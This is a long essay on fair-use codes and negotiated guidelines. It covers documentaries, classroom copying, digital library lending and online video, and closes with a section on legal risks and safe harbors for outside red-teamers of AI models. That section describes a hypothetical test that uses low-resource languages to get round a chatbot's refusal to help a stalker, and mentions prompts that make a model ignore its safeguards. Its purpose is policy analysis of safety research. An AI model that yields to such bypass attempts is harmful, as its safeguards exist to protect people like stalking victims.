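The Tenth Circuit withdrew its 2024 ruling, asked for new briefs on documentaries and *Warhol*, and heard the case again. Thirty-four law professors, including Peter Jaszi and James Gibson, filed a brief supporting Netflix. On 30 April 2026 the panel unanimously held that all four factors favoured fair use, in an opinion by Chief Judge Holmes, who had also written the 2024 ruling.

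Under the new opinion, a use with a sufficiently different purpose needs no further justification, because it adds to public knowledge without replacing the original. If the purposes are close, the user needs a specific reason to copy that work, such as commenting on it. Sepi's video commemorates Maldonado, while *Tiger King* used it to show Exotic's showmanship, even at a funeral. These purposes differed enough that the producers did not have to comment on the video itself.

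Netflix made money from the series, but the court found that very little of it came from the clip itself. As for the nature of the work, the video was factual and the public had already seen it. The producers used no more of it than they needed to make their point.

The court's analysis of market harm may matter more to filmmakers than the rest of the opinion. The producers had paid Joe Exotic and the zoo's new owner for footage that included the disputed videos, and Sepi's lawyers presented the payment as a sign of market harm. The Tenth Circuit rejected that argument because people may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit, and judges can't assume that an owner is entitled to sell permission for the use in dispute. Sepi had also never licensed any of his work.

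This is close to what Rothman had asked for, and it interrupts the cycle that Gibson described. In that circuit, a filmmaker who pays for one clip out of caution does not weaken the argument for using the next one without paying. But the protection is strongest for clearly transformative uses, and the court added that the other three factors would have outweighed slight market harm anyway.

The judges never mention the filmmakers' statement in their opinion. They thank the groups that filed briefs, including the five film organisations whose 2024 brief cited the statement, so they may well have known of it. But every step of their reasoning rests on court decisions, legal scholarship and other legal texts, and none of it depends on the statement.

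Authors Alliance's *Tiger King 2*, a commentary by one of the groups that had sought rehearing, finds that the result "largely aligns" with filmmakers' best practices. That is fair for the outcome, but under those practices the producers should have done more. If the clip counts as part of a historical sequence, they should have looked for a substitute, tried to license the clip on reasonable terms and identified its owner. Crediting the owner played no part in the court's reasoning, and the judges were not persuaded by the argument from Sepi's lawyers that the producers could have filmed the funeral themselves.

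The case supports Madison's theory fairly well. The judges called the clip "classic documentary-style borrowing" and said it was similar to the uses in earlier documentary cases, so they recognised a familiar practice, and this helped the defendants. But they did not defer to that practice. The filmmakers' brief had quoted a decision that presumes documentary uses to be fair, and the court held that no such presumption exists. It cited the Elvis Presley biography as a documentary whose makers lost because they used long clips as entertainment.

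The judges learned about documentary practice partly from a UCLA law review article by Karen Shatzkin and Dale Cohen, which they cited repeatedly. Cohen was also one of the 34 professors. An account of how filmmakers work therefore influenced the court, but it came as legal scholarship tied to the cases.

### Four uses for a code in a lawsuit

Much of the disagreement about what codes can do in court comes from treating four different uses as one.

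A code could serve as **authority**, a text that judges follow or at least treat as a persuasive account of the law. The *Restatement of the Law, Copyright* served this way in *Whyte Monkee*. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private organisation of judges, lawyers and professors with no more power to make law than a filmmakers' association has. The Authors Alliance commentator knew of no earlier appeals court that had cited it. So judges will consider a private body's account of the law, but the *Restatement* summarises decided cases, while the filmmakers' statement gives one profession's view of its own conduct. Madison doesn't claim that kind of authority for the codes.

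As **evidence of custom**, a code would show what people in a trade do and leave the judge to decide its legal effect. The 2026 ruling makes this less promising than the drafters had hoped. The court discounted what the producers paid, which weakened the kind of custom that had hurt users. But a judge who focuses on the purpose of a use and whether it replaces the original has less need for evidence of any custom, including the filmmakers'. Negligence law, by contrast, gives custom an established role.

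The filmmakers also expected their statement to be **evidence of good faith**, but the Supreme Court has since made such evidence less useful for proving fair use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) it doubted that bad faith matters to fair use at all, and in *Warhol* it directed judges to consider what a user objectively did with a work. Good faith still matters when a court sets statutory damages, because the maximum for each work is five times higher if the infringement was wilful. A director who followed the statement and a lawyer's advice has a good argument that any infringement was not wilful. For a film that uses clips from 100 works, winning that argument would lower the maximum from $15 million to $3 million.

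Lawyers have used the statement as a record that helps them argue. In an opinion letter, they use it to compare a clip with conditions the insurer already knows. In a brief, they use it to show judges how many people have arranged their work around earlier rulings. Neither use requires a judge to defer to filmmakers, but both depend on favourable cases. Until the Tenth Circuit withdrew its 2024 opinion, a lawyer in Oklahoma who showed that an illustrative clip met every condition in the statement would still have had to warn the director that the first fair use factor would probably count against it.

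## Guidelines that became limits and a library statement that lost in court

Judges have so far decided documentary cases without relying on the filmmakers' statement. They have relied on an older text about copying in schools, mostly against the people who made the copies. That text is a negotiated guideline, meaning one agreed between those who want to use something and those who can object to the use. Publishers, authors and educators agreed on it in 1976.

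### A minimum for teachers

While Congress was rewriting the copyright statute in the 1970s, teachers wanted to know how much they could photocopy for a class. The House committee refused to exempt them from copyright. At hearings in June 1975, the subcommittee's chairman, Robert Kastenmeier, and other members urged teachers and copyright owners to settle the question between themselves. On 19 March 1976 they reached an agreement, which most people call the Classroom Guidelines. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Reproduction of Copyrighted Works by Educators and Librarians* reprints it in full.

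A teacher may make a single copy of an article or a book chapter for research or to prepare a lesson. Copies for the whole class have to pass three tests:

- **Brevity.** The teacher may copy a complete poem of under 250 words or a complete prose piece of under 2,500. From other prose works, the limit is 1,000 words or 10%, whichever is less, but the teacher may always take 500.
- **Spontaneity.** The teacher must have had the idea so close to the lesson that there was no time to ask for permission.
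- **Cumulative effect.** The copies may serve only one course, and the teacher may do this no more than nine times a term.

Teachers also may not use copies to replace an anthology, or hand out the same item again the next term.

Under the guidelines, an English teacher may copy all of a 2,400-word short story for a class. If the story has 3,000 words, 10% is only 300, so the teacher may copy 500 words instead, about a sixth of the story, and finish the paragraph. A teacher who planned the lesson over the summer had time to write to the publisher and so may not copy either story, although none of the four fair-use factors depends on when a lesson was planned.

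Rothman writes that large publishers dominated the negotiations and that no educators' organisation signed, but the second claim seems wrong, since the printed agreement has a signature for an ad hoc committee of educational institutions. The National Education Association also sent Congress a telegram supporting the bill and praising the compromise. But the national associations of university professors and law schools strongly objected that the limits were too tight for university teaching. Peter Jaszi later testified in court that the guidelines had been forced on educators.

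The House committee answered the professors by pointing to the agreement's first sentence, which describes the guidelines as "the minimum and not the maximum standards of educational fair use". The agreement adds that copying beyond the limits may still be fair. The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final bill accepted the guidelines as part of their understanding of fair use.

### How the minimum became a maximum

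Publishers sued New York University over course readings in 1982, and the university settled the next year. Its 1983 policy required professors to follow the Classroom Guidelines. If professors went further without approval from the university's lawyers and were sued, the university would not protect them. The University of California and the University of Virginia adopted similar policies later in the decade. Harvard's Berkman Center estimated in 2006 that 80% of American universities complied with the guidelines, according to Rothman.

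University lawyers could reach this result even if they read the agreement correctly. A careful lawyer would have known that copying the 3,000-word story might be fair use. But the House committee had promised certainty only below the limits, where "teachers will know that copying within the guidelines is fair use". Above them, the lawyer had to go back to the four factors. Being too bold would cost the university money, while being too cautious would make some students miss a story at no cost to the university. Professors can also count words without legal help, so a numerical limit is much easier to enforce on a large campus than a standard.

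After the settlement, many universities and copy shops also began to buy licences for course readings, although no court had required them to. As in Gibson's cycle, judges later counted those licences against the copy shops that refused to buy them.

Judges also treated the guidelines as limits. In *Marcus v. Rowley* (1983), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a fair use defence because the copying of class materials had exceeded the guidelines. In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), a trial judge in New York ruled against a chain of copy shops that sold packets of readings, citing the guidelines' ban on copying that replaces anthologies. Kinko's own staff handbook had noted that its practices went beyond the guidelines. Although the guidelines were supposed to be a minimum, the judge took this as a sign of bad faith, and the handbook helped to prove wilful infringement.

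The packet cases might well have ended the same way without the guidelines, because the copy shops made money from whole chapters and articles that students would otherwise have had to buy. Rothman accepts that licensing readings written mainly for students may be appropriate. The guidelines' harm is clearer on campus, where the same numerical limits applied to teachers who copied for no profit and never went to court.

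Cambridge University Press and other publishers eventually sued Georgia State University for putting book excerpts on electronic reserve, a library service that lets students read assigned texts online. The publishers argued that the copying was unfair because it exceeded the 1976 Classroom Guidelines. The trial judge rejected that argument in 2012, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta agreed with the judge in 2014.

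The trial judge had replaced the old numbers with a new one, generally allowing one chapter, or 10% of a book with fewer than ten chapters. The appeals court rejected this too, because fair use requires a judgment on each work. *Rulifying Fair Use*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, criticises the appeals court for treating rules and standards as mutually exclusive, when judges could gradually work out specific rules within a general standard. The ruling removed an unofficial maximum for universities without giving them a reliable minimum. Both courts also took into account whether a university could easily buy a licence for a digital excerpt, so the circularity in the fourth factor remained.

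Some universities have changed their policies. New York University dropped its 1983 requirement at the start of 2014, and its professors can now assess fair use with librarians and lawyers. The University of Minnesota defends professors who reasonably believed that their copying was fair, even if it exceeded the guidelines. Minnesota's policy is close to the test Congress wrote into § 504(c)(2) for nonprofit schools and libraries.

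### A hundred organisations and no agreement

In the early 1990s the Clinton administration set up a group to study copyright on the coming "information superhighway". The group doubted that guidelines written for photocopiers would work for digital material, and brought copyright owners and users together to write new ones. The Conference on Fair Use first met on 21 September 1994 with 40 organisations and grew to about 100, including research libraries, school boards, publishers, record companies and film studios. *The Conference on Fair Use* (Lehman, 1998), the official final report, records that the organisers encouraged everyone to follow the "successful" example of the Classroom Guidelines.

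The opening statements were already far apart. Some participants wanted fair use broadened, while others said that it should not be enlarged because digital works were easier to copy. Some claimed a right to browse, quote and extract from works online. Others replied that owners should not have to donate access. After presentations on 21 topics, the conference divided the work among six groups:

- **Digital images.** The group finished a draft in November 1996, but many organisations considered some of its requirements unworkable. A one-year trial was supposed to improve it. The group stopped meeting after an initial session in the autumn of 1997.
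- **Distance learning.** The draft covered only live teaching, because the group thought that the technology and market for courses students take in their own time were still too new. Several organisations objected to this gap, and the group also stopped meeting.
- **Educational multimedia.** The Consortium of College and University Media Centers led this work. Many owners and institutions endorsed its draft, but some academic and library groups did not.
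- **Electronic reserves.** Talks broke down in late 1995. Some members wrote a draft anyway, which seven organisations supported and eight opposed.
- **Loans between libraries.** Members agreed that it was too early to write guidelines for sending digital documents.
- **Software in libraries.** The conference adopted a set of worked examples and decided that it needed no guidelines.

The Association of American Publishers and the Association of Research Libraries both opposed the draft on electronic reserves, presumably for opposite reasons. The whole conference adopted only one text, on software, which left little to negotiate because it applied legal rules that the participants already considered clear.

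Lehman attributes the failure to competing interests, immature technology and a market that was still experimenting. The history of the Classroom Guidelines gave educators another reason to refuse. If they accepted a numerical limit that was too low, their own lawyers might enforce it for decades, whereas without an agreement they could still rely on the four factors. The organisers first planned to submit the results to Congress as legislative history, which would have given the results the kind of authority the 1976 text had. Participants dropped that plan in May 1997, according to the *CONFU Report* by NINCH, a coalition of arts and humanities organisations.

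An agreement that failed nationally could still become a local limit. The media centres' consortium kept its multimedia guidelines until it endorsed the 2012 library code.

### Crews's criticism of guidelines

Kenneth Crews ran a university copyright centre in Indianapolis and helped lead the group on electronic reserves. In *The Law of Fair Use and the Illusion of Fair-Use Guidelines* (2001), he examined the guidelines' texts and origins, and how courts and government bodies had cited them. He concluded that the guidelines bear little, if any, relationship to the law of fair use.

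Crews attributes this to people mistaking a settlement for a standard. Two sides with opposed interests bargain until they reach a number both can tolerate. That number then looks like a shared view of what is right because representatives of both sides took part, and like law because it appears in a congressional report or a government publication. Crews calls both appearances "illusory" and argues that they did serious harm, since people who learn the guidelines stop learning the law and lose confidence in it.

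According to Crews, guidelines also are not a safe harbor, meaning they do not guarantee that conduct within their stated conditions will avoid liability. The relief Congress had given educators for reasonable mistakes was more useful. The UMass Medical School library's *Fair Use Guidelines* likewise warns that relying on such texts gives people "a false sense of security".

This is legally correct, but it probably understates the practical value of the 1976 text. A publisher would have had a hard time suing a teacher who copied a 240-word poem when its own trade association had signed a statement that this was fair and Congress had accepted it. The drafts from the 1990s offered no such protection because owners had not agreed to them. A negotiated guideline therefore has an advantage over a practitioner-written code, because the other side has consented to it. In exchange, the 1976 text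 set limits that made much of teachers' work look unlawful.

Librarians took Crews's article as a reason to write their code without publishers. The Association of Research Libraries' *Further Information on Fair Use & the Best Practices Approach* cites it to show the harm of letting owners decide how others may use their rights. But only half of Crews's argument supports this. Excluding publishers avoids negotiated numerical limits, but a code published by a professional association can be mistaken for law just as easily. An insurer that accepts only clips within the four situations in the filmmakers' code makes the same mistake as a university that treats a word count as a legal limit.

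Crews later applied the argument in court. In an expert report for the Georgia State case (Crews 2009), Crews responded to the publishers' experts on whether buying licences could replace a university policy on fair use.

### One copy owned, one copy lent

A library can lend a printed book until it wears out, but publishers set different terms for e-books. By 2019, three of the four publishers in the later lawsuit had stopped selling public libraries permanent licences, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024). HarperCollins offered licences that expired after 26 loans, or about a year of consecutive two-week loans, and Hachette's expired after two years. Some publishers also charged libraries more for an e-book than the printed book's retail price.

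Controlled digital lending lets a library avoid these terms by scanning a book it already owns. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* explains the main condition, that the printed and digital copies in circulation never outnumber the printed copies the library owns. A library that owns three copies of a novel and has lent two of them can lend one scan, and the next reader has to wait. Software stops readers from keeping or sharing the file.

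In 2018 a group of lawyers and librarians published a Position Statement on Controlled Digital Lending, arguing that the practice was fair use. The drafters included David Hansen, Kyle Courtney and someone who worked for the Internet Archive. Libraries and individual experts signed the statement. Hansen and Courtney also wrote a longer white paper, which HathiTrust (2023), a digital library run by research institutions, cited in the lawsuit.

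Copyright law lets anyone who owns a lawful copy of a book lend it. The drafters argued that lending a scan while the printed copy stays on the shelf has the same effect, because only one person at a time reads each copy the library paid for. Public Knowledge, a users' rights group, describes the practice as ordinary library lending with online access added.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit best known for preserving old web pages, had been lending scans of books since 2011. It eventually offered 3.2 million copyrighted books, and readers borrowed about 70,000 a day. In 2018 it also began to count printed books that partner libraries held but did not circulate, so if a partner owned a book the Archive had already scanned, the Archive could lend one more copy. Sixty-two libraries had joined by December 2021.

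When schools and libraries closed in March 2020, the Archive suspended the ratio and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same book at once. Four large publishers sued on 1 June over 127 books, and the Archive restored its limits two weeks later (Stempel, 2024, *Major Book Publishers Defeat Internet Archive Appeal Over Digital Scanning*). The publishers won in the trial court in March 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024.

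The emergency programme may have provoked the lawsuit, but the Archive didn't lose because of it. The appeals court ruled that lending whole scanned books was not fair use, even with one digital loan for each printed copy. The trial judge had also ruled against the ordinary programme, adding that the same reasoning applied "even more forcefully" to the emergency one.

### Why the libraries' argument failed

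A documentary that shows eight seconds of a hospital drama uses the clip for a different purpose, and its viewers still have a reason to watch the drama. Someone who borrows a scan of *The Catcher in the Rye* can read the whole novel, as they would in print. The trial judge found that the scans served the same purpose as the originals and that the Archive had copied the books in full, so the first and third fair use factors both favoured the publishers.

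Copying whole books can be fair use. In 2015 the same appeals court had ruled that Google could scan millions of books, because people could search them but read only short extracts. The Archive's copying was harder to defend because it gave readers the complete text.

The Archive's lending also competed directly with the publishers' e-book licences. All 127 books were available as licensed e-books, and more than 93% of public libraries lent e-books. The Archive's marketing to librarians included a presentation subtitled "Or, You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" The trial judge called the scans "a competing substitute" for library licences. On appeal, Judge Beth Robinson wrote that a ruling for the Archive would permit "widescale copying that deprives creators of compensation", as MediaPost's *Internet Archive's E-Book Lending Infringes Copyright, Appeals Court Says* reported.

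The ratio of loans to printed copies limited how many people could read a book at once, but publishers lost money when a library used a scan instead of buying a licence, which could happen with a single reader. The filmmakers' conditions more directly addressed the harm they might cause, since they required a director to keep quotations short and to buy historical clips that were available at a reasonable price.

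Lending scans only of books that publishers don't license electronically might have been easier to defend, because libraries would not have been avoiding the price of an e-book. The trial judge limited the injunction to books that publishers do license electronically, which left open whether libraries may lend scans of the rest. Colorado-Boulder's library similarly decided to copy VHS tapes only if nobody sold a commercial version.

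The publishers were also well organised and had a strong reason to sue. A television studio loses very little from one clip in one documentary, and may spend more on lawyers than it could recover. The publishers, by contrast, were defending a growing market against a service with 5.9 million users. Authors' societies, record companies, photographers and the Motion Picture Association all filed briefs on their side. The Copyright Alliance's *Hachette Book Group, et al., v. Internet Archive* calls controlled digital lending "a contrived theory". In the same year, the Motion Picture Association defended Netflix's right to use clips without a licence, since its members need short clips themselves but don't need other companies to give away whole works.

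Libraries were less united than the position statement might suggest, and the briefs on appeal showed no shared view. Nine library and e-book organisations and 218 librarians supported the Archive. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries, which sponsored the 2012 code, filed a brief supporting neither side, and so did HathiTrust. They may have wanted to protect other library practices from a bad ruling.

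No court had approved lending whole scanned books in place of licensed ones, so the drafters argued by analogy from printed books. The filmmakers also had few cases to rely on, but they had won six of nine. The Archive didn't need an insurer or broadcaster to approve its plans, so it could start lending before a court decided whether that was legal. A filmmaker who wanted to show a whole Hollywood film for free would have had trouble finding a lawyer to sign the opinion letter, and the project would have ended without one.

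### A dancing child and a record company

In October 2007 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several allied groups and university centres published fair use principles for user-generated video, the clips that ordinary people upload to sites such as YouTube. They were responding to media companies that wanted software to block infringing uploads. Under the principles, a site should block a video automatically only if its picture and sound both match the same copyrighted work and that work makes up nearly the whole upload.

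Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music had it removed in June 2007, and Lenz sued. The footage was Lenz's own, so software following the principles would have left the video up. Universal dismissed the principles, which was easy to do because the foundation that published them was also representing Lenz, and they had appeared four months after the removal.

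The federal appeals court held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before demanding that a site remove a video. But the owner only has to honestly believe the use is unfair, even if that belief is unreasonable. The case therefore depended on what Universal had believed, and a text describing what uploaders considered fair could do little to prove that.

YouTube also had little reason to follow the users' principles. Under American copyright law, a site avoids liability for its users' uploads if, among other things, it removes them promptly when an owner complains. A video site that ignored Universal would risk that protection for a user who paid it nothing, whereas an insurer in 2007 could sell more policies by accepting fair use.

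The principles also had no organised profession behind them. The 2008 code for online video had the same weakness, and Rothman argues that it allows too much. For example, one video combined clips from *The Office* and the film *Evan Almighty* to imagine an episode directed by Clint Eastwood. The research behind the code treated the video as fair, and the drafters classed it as commentary. Rothman replies that if this is commentary, so is almost any mixture of clips, and owners could never build a market for licensing them. Anonymous uploaders have little to lose from such generous readings, whereas a trade that depends on insurers has a reason to avoid them.

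### The five texts compared

| Text | Author | Closeness to precedent | Harm to others | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmmakers' statement, 2005 | Filmmakers' groups, with two professors | Fairly close; filmmakers had won six of nine recent cases | Usually small; short clips rarely replace the original | Insurers and broadcasters, who could gain from accepting it | Insurers routinely cover clips that a lawyer approves |
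| Classroom Guidelines, 1976 | Publishers, authors and an educators' committee | Congress accepted them, but the numbers came from bargaining | Small within the limits | University lawyers, who gained certainty | Most universities treated the minimum as a maximum |
| Conference on Fair Use drafts, 1994–98 | Owners and users together | Little law on digital copying | Disputed; digital markets were new | Universities and libraries, which were divided | No consensus on guidelines; some institutions used the multimedia draft |
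| Controlled digital lending statement, 2018 | Lawyers and librarians | Distant; it argued from the lending of printed books | Large; whole books that publishers also license | None outside the library | The Internet Archive lost in 2023 and 2024 |
| User-generated video principles, 2007 | Digital-rights groups and university centres | Mixed; few cases on home videos | Small for a home video, disputed for mixtures of clips | Video sites, which risked liability if they ignored owners | Universal dismissed them |

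The Classroom Guidelines failed teachers, but they were adopted more widely than anything the filmmakers or librarians wrote. An estimated 80% of universities complied with them, and they worked well for publishers for decades. People who control a practice will readily adopt a text that lowers their own risk, whether or not it helps the people who need their consent. Filmmakers' interests happened to match those of insurers, who could charge for covering a clip that the director wanted to keep.

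The comparison also suggests that a profession can settle its own norms more easily when its members do little harm to others. That would explain why the filmmakers' statement survived and controlled digital lending did not. But those two texts differ in every column of the table. Perhaps the librarians would have lost with any text once four publishers decided to sue, or perhaps a cautious insurer would have limited them to books that nobody sells electronically. Comparing five texts that differ in so many ways cannot separate the effect of harm from the effects of precedent, gatekeepers or a determined opponent.

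A court examined the argument for controlled digital lending in full, but the filmmakers' statement has had no comparable test. In *Aguiar v. Webb*, a copyright owner sued a filmmaker who claimed to have followed the statement, and the parties settled in 2010 before any court ruled on its merits. Insurers' experience shows that such suits are rare enough to cover at an affordable price, but not that filmmakers would win them.

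The Classroom Guidelines may have become limits for reasons other than their use of numbers. Israeli universities also chose a numerical minimum, a fifth of a book, but they set it themselves and gave lecturers someone to ask about longer excerpts. If Israeli lecturers now rarely copy more than a fifth, the use of a number is probably to blame. If they often copy more, the American problem probably came from how low publishers had bargained the limits and how universities enforced them. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much Israeli lecturers copy.

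## Legal risks for outside evaluators of AI models

Third-party evaluators, meaning people and organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims, can lose access to a model even if everything they did was lawful. They usually have to test a frontier model on the developer's computers, through an account that the developer can close. By contrast, a librarian who wants to scan a book already has it on the shelf, and a director who wants to quote a film can buy the DVD.

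Developers invite some outsiders to evaluate their models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described a network of outside testers who look for new risks, assessments by specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and research that the company funds. Because invited testers have permission, the legal risk falls mainly on people who test released models without it.

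### What one test can violate

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a stalker find a former partner's address when asked in English, and a university researcher wants to know whether it will help someone who asks in Zulu. (Researchers have found that safeguards can fail in languages with little training data.) The researcher sends 300 requests from an ordinary paid account, and the chatbot complies with a few of them.

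An outside researcher who tests a model for flaws has probably broken a contract. A developer's usage policy lists what users may not ask a model for, and anyone who violates the policy also violates the terms of service. The developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited many of the methods that outsiders had used to find flaws. The companies often claimed to support independent research, but did not make clear when a test would be exempt.

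The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, poses a more serious threat. It covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. A developer could argue that its terms of service define what it has authorized. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. But the Court left open whether a contract, and not only a technical barrier, can restrict access to part of a computer. If the developer closes a researcher's account and the researcher opens another, the developer has a stronger case, because it has plainly withdrawn permission.

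Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, would also apply if using prompts to get around a model's refusals counted as breaking a lock on copyrighted software.

Some tests carry legal risk even if the developer approves of them. In some places, asking an image generator for sexual pictures of children can be a crime even if the person is testing its safeguards, and a company cannot waive criminal law.

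### What has happened and what researchers fear

Longpre and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research by early 2024, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers but described one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company had blocked credit cards and email addresses.

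Outside evaluators have mostly feared lawsuits rather than faced them. Longpre and colleagues point to legal threats against conventional security researchers, but they cite no case in which an AI developer sued someone for a good-faith test. The closest example is OpenAI's defense against the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. Midjourney was blunter, warning in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

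Researchers also described how these fears affected their work. Some picked safer subjects, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. Others showed their findings only to close contacts because they weren't sure they could publish. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Longpre added that some worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the companies as implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

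This is weaker evidence than the interviews with filmmakers in *Untold Stories*, because Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations among themselves and people they worked with, and were arguing for a particular remedy. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone the risk had deterred altogether, so it may understate the problem. At the October 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for legal protection of security testing, said that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for new protections, which implies that advocates were still short of them.

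A lawyer's opinion letter could eventually persuade a filmmaker's insurer. An evaluator could get an equally good letter confirming that the Zulu test was lawful, but the developer could agree with it and still close the evaluator's account.

### Protection for security research

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, plan the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

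The policy protects testers only from federal prosecutors. A company can still sue, and a later administration could change the policy without Congress's approval. The policy also covers only security research. The Zulu test might qualify, since the researcher is looking for a way around a safeguard. A researcher who checks whether a model gives worse career advice to people with Black-sounding names isn't bypassing a safeguard, and would have more trouble calling the work security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output among the subjects that existing protections may not cover. According to the same analysis, the Justice Department had begun to explore protection for people who report AI flaws.

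Researchers tried to close part of this gap through the three-yearly exemptions from Section 1201. The panel at an April 2024 hearing included Longpre, Geiger, a copyright owners' group, and the organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists no frontier developer among the speakers, although the exemption concerned testing their systems. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of protecting AI research.

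In October 2024 the Office refused an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. But part of its reason was good news for testers. In the Office's view, three common methods do not break Section 1201 in the first place:

- using prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
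- opening a new account after the developer has suspended the old one;
- getting around limits on how many requests a user may send in a given time.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls this a partial win. Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, who wrote the analysis, had an interest in the outcome because the Hacking Policy Council had asked for the clarification, but the description seems fair. Unlike an exemption, which would have expired after three years, a reading of the statute has no expiry date. But it does not bind a judge, and it doesn't help a tester who has to break encryption for a purpose other than security. It also has no effect on contracts or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researcher who opens a second account to finish the Zulu test has probably not violated Section 1201, but may have breached a contract and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

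The next Section 1201 exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes. Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026) gives a partial list of these classes, which covers captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not testing AI. The Office intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which is included in its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026).

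The Office plans to keep another exemption, which lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the digital locks on e-books and films for text and data mining under certain conditions. The Office has confirmed that this includes compiling data to train an AI model. A professor may therefore be allowed to break a lock to train a model, but no equivalent exemption covers breaking one to test someone else's model for bias.

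### Safe harbors from the developers

A developer can remove much of the legal risk on its own. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorized, and the computer's owner can authorize it. If a company states in a safe harbor that it considers a type of research authorized, it gives up most of its case against anyone who does that research.

Some developers already had safe harbors in early 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found them too narrow. These safe harbors generally covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account, but not most flaws in a model's output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's judgment of their motives.

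The 2024 paper proposed two commitments, and an accompanying open letter urged companies to make them.

A **legal safe harbor** is a company's promise not to sue people who do good-faith research under its disclosure rules. The company treats their work as authorized, waives the terms of service that would forbid it, and makes no claim under Section 1201. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company says that the research was done in good faith.

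Under a **technical safe harbor**, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, restores accounts it has closed by mistake, and offers an appeal. It does not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers test only the systems the company has included, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the Zulu test produced a real person's address, the researcher would have to stop, report it, and delete every copy.

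Stalkers might claim to be researchers. The legal promise handles this fairly well because a court or company can review afterwards what someone did, and a stalker who used the address could hardly show that the purpose was research. The technical promise is harder to keep because the developer has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still coming in, and the researcher's 300 requests look just like a stalker's. The developer can suspend the account and let the researcher appeal, which interrupts the study, or have someone approve researchers in advance, which gives that person power over who may test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers.

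Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. The change was small, but it shows that a well-drafted text can persuade a developer without a lawsuit or a new statute. Few other companies followed. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

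### Reporting flaws and the HackerOne text

Even a researcher who has permission to test may not know what to do with the results. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test the security of conventional software, told the 2024 workshop that that field has standard rules on whom to notify and when. For AI models, Carlini's procedure was to write a paper and post it online. If a flaw in one developer's model also affects every company that has built a product on the model, it isn't obvious whom to notify first.

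In 2025 Longpre and a larger group addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and come with a safe harbor, and a way to send each report to every company it concerns. This is closer to a professional code than the 2024 proposal, which consisted mostly of promises for companies to make.

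HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws to companies, turned some of these ideas into a standard text. It had offered a safe harbor for ordinary security research since 2022, and in January 2026 it announced a separate one for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt the new safe harbor promise to treat such research as authorized, refrain from legal action, waive restrictive terms to a limited extent, and support researchers if third parties bring claims. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give AI researchers protection similar to what the Justice Department had offered security researchers.

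Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for AI, a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether an evaluator acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to best practices and standards. The company also may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

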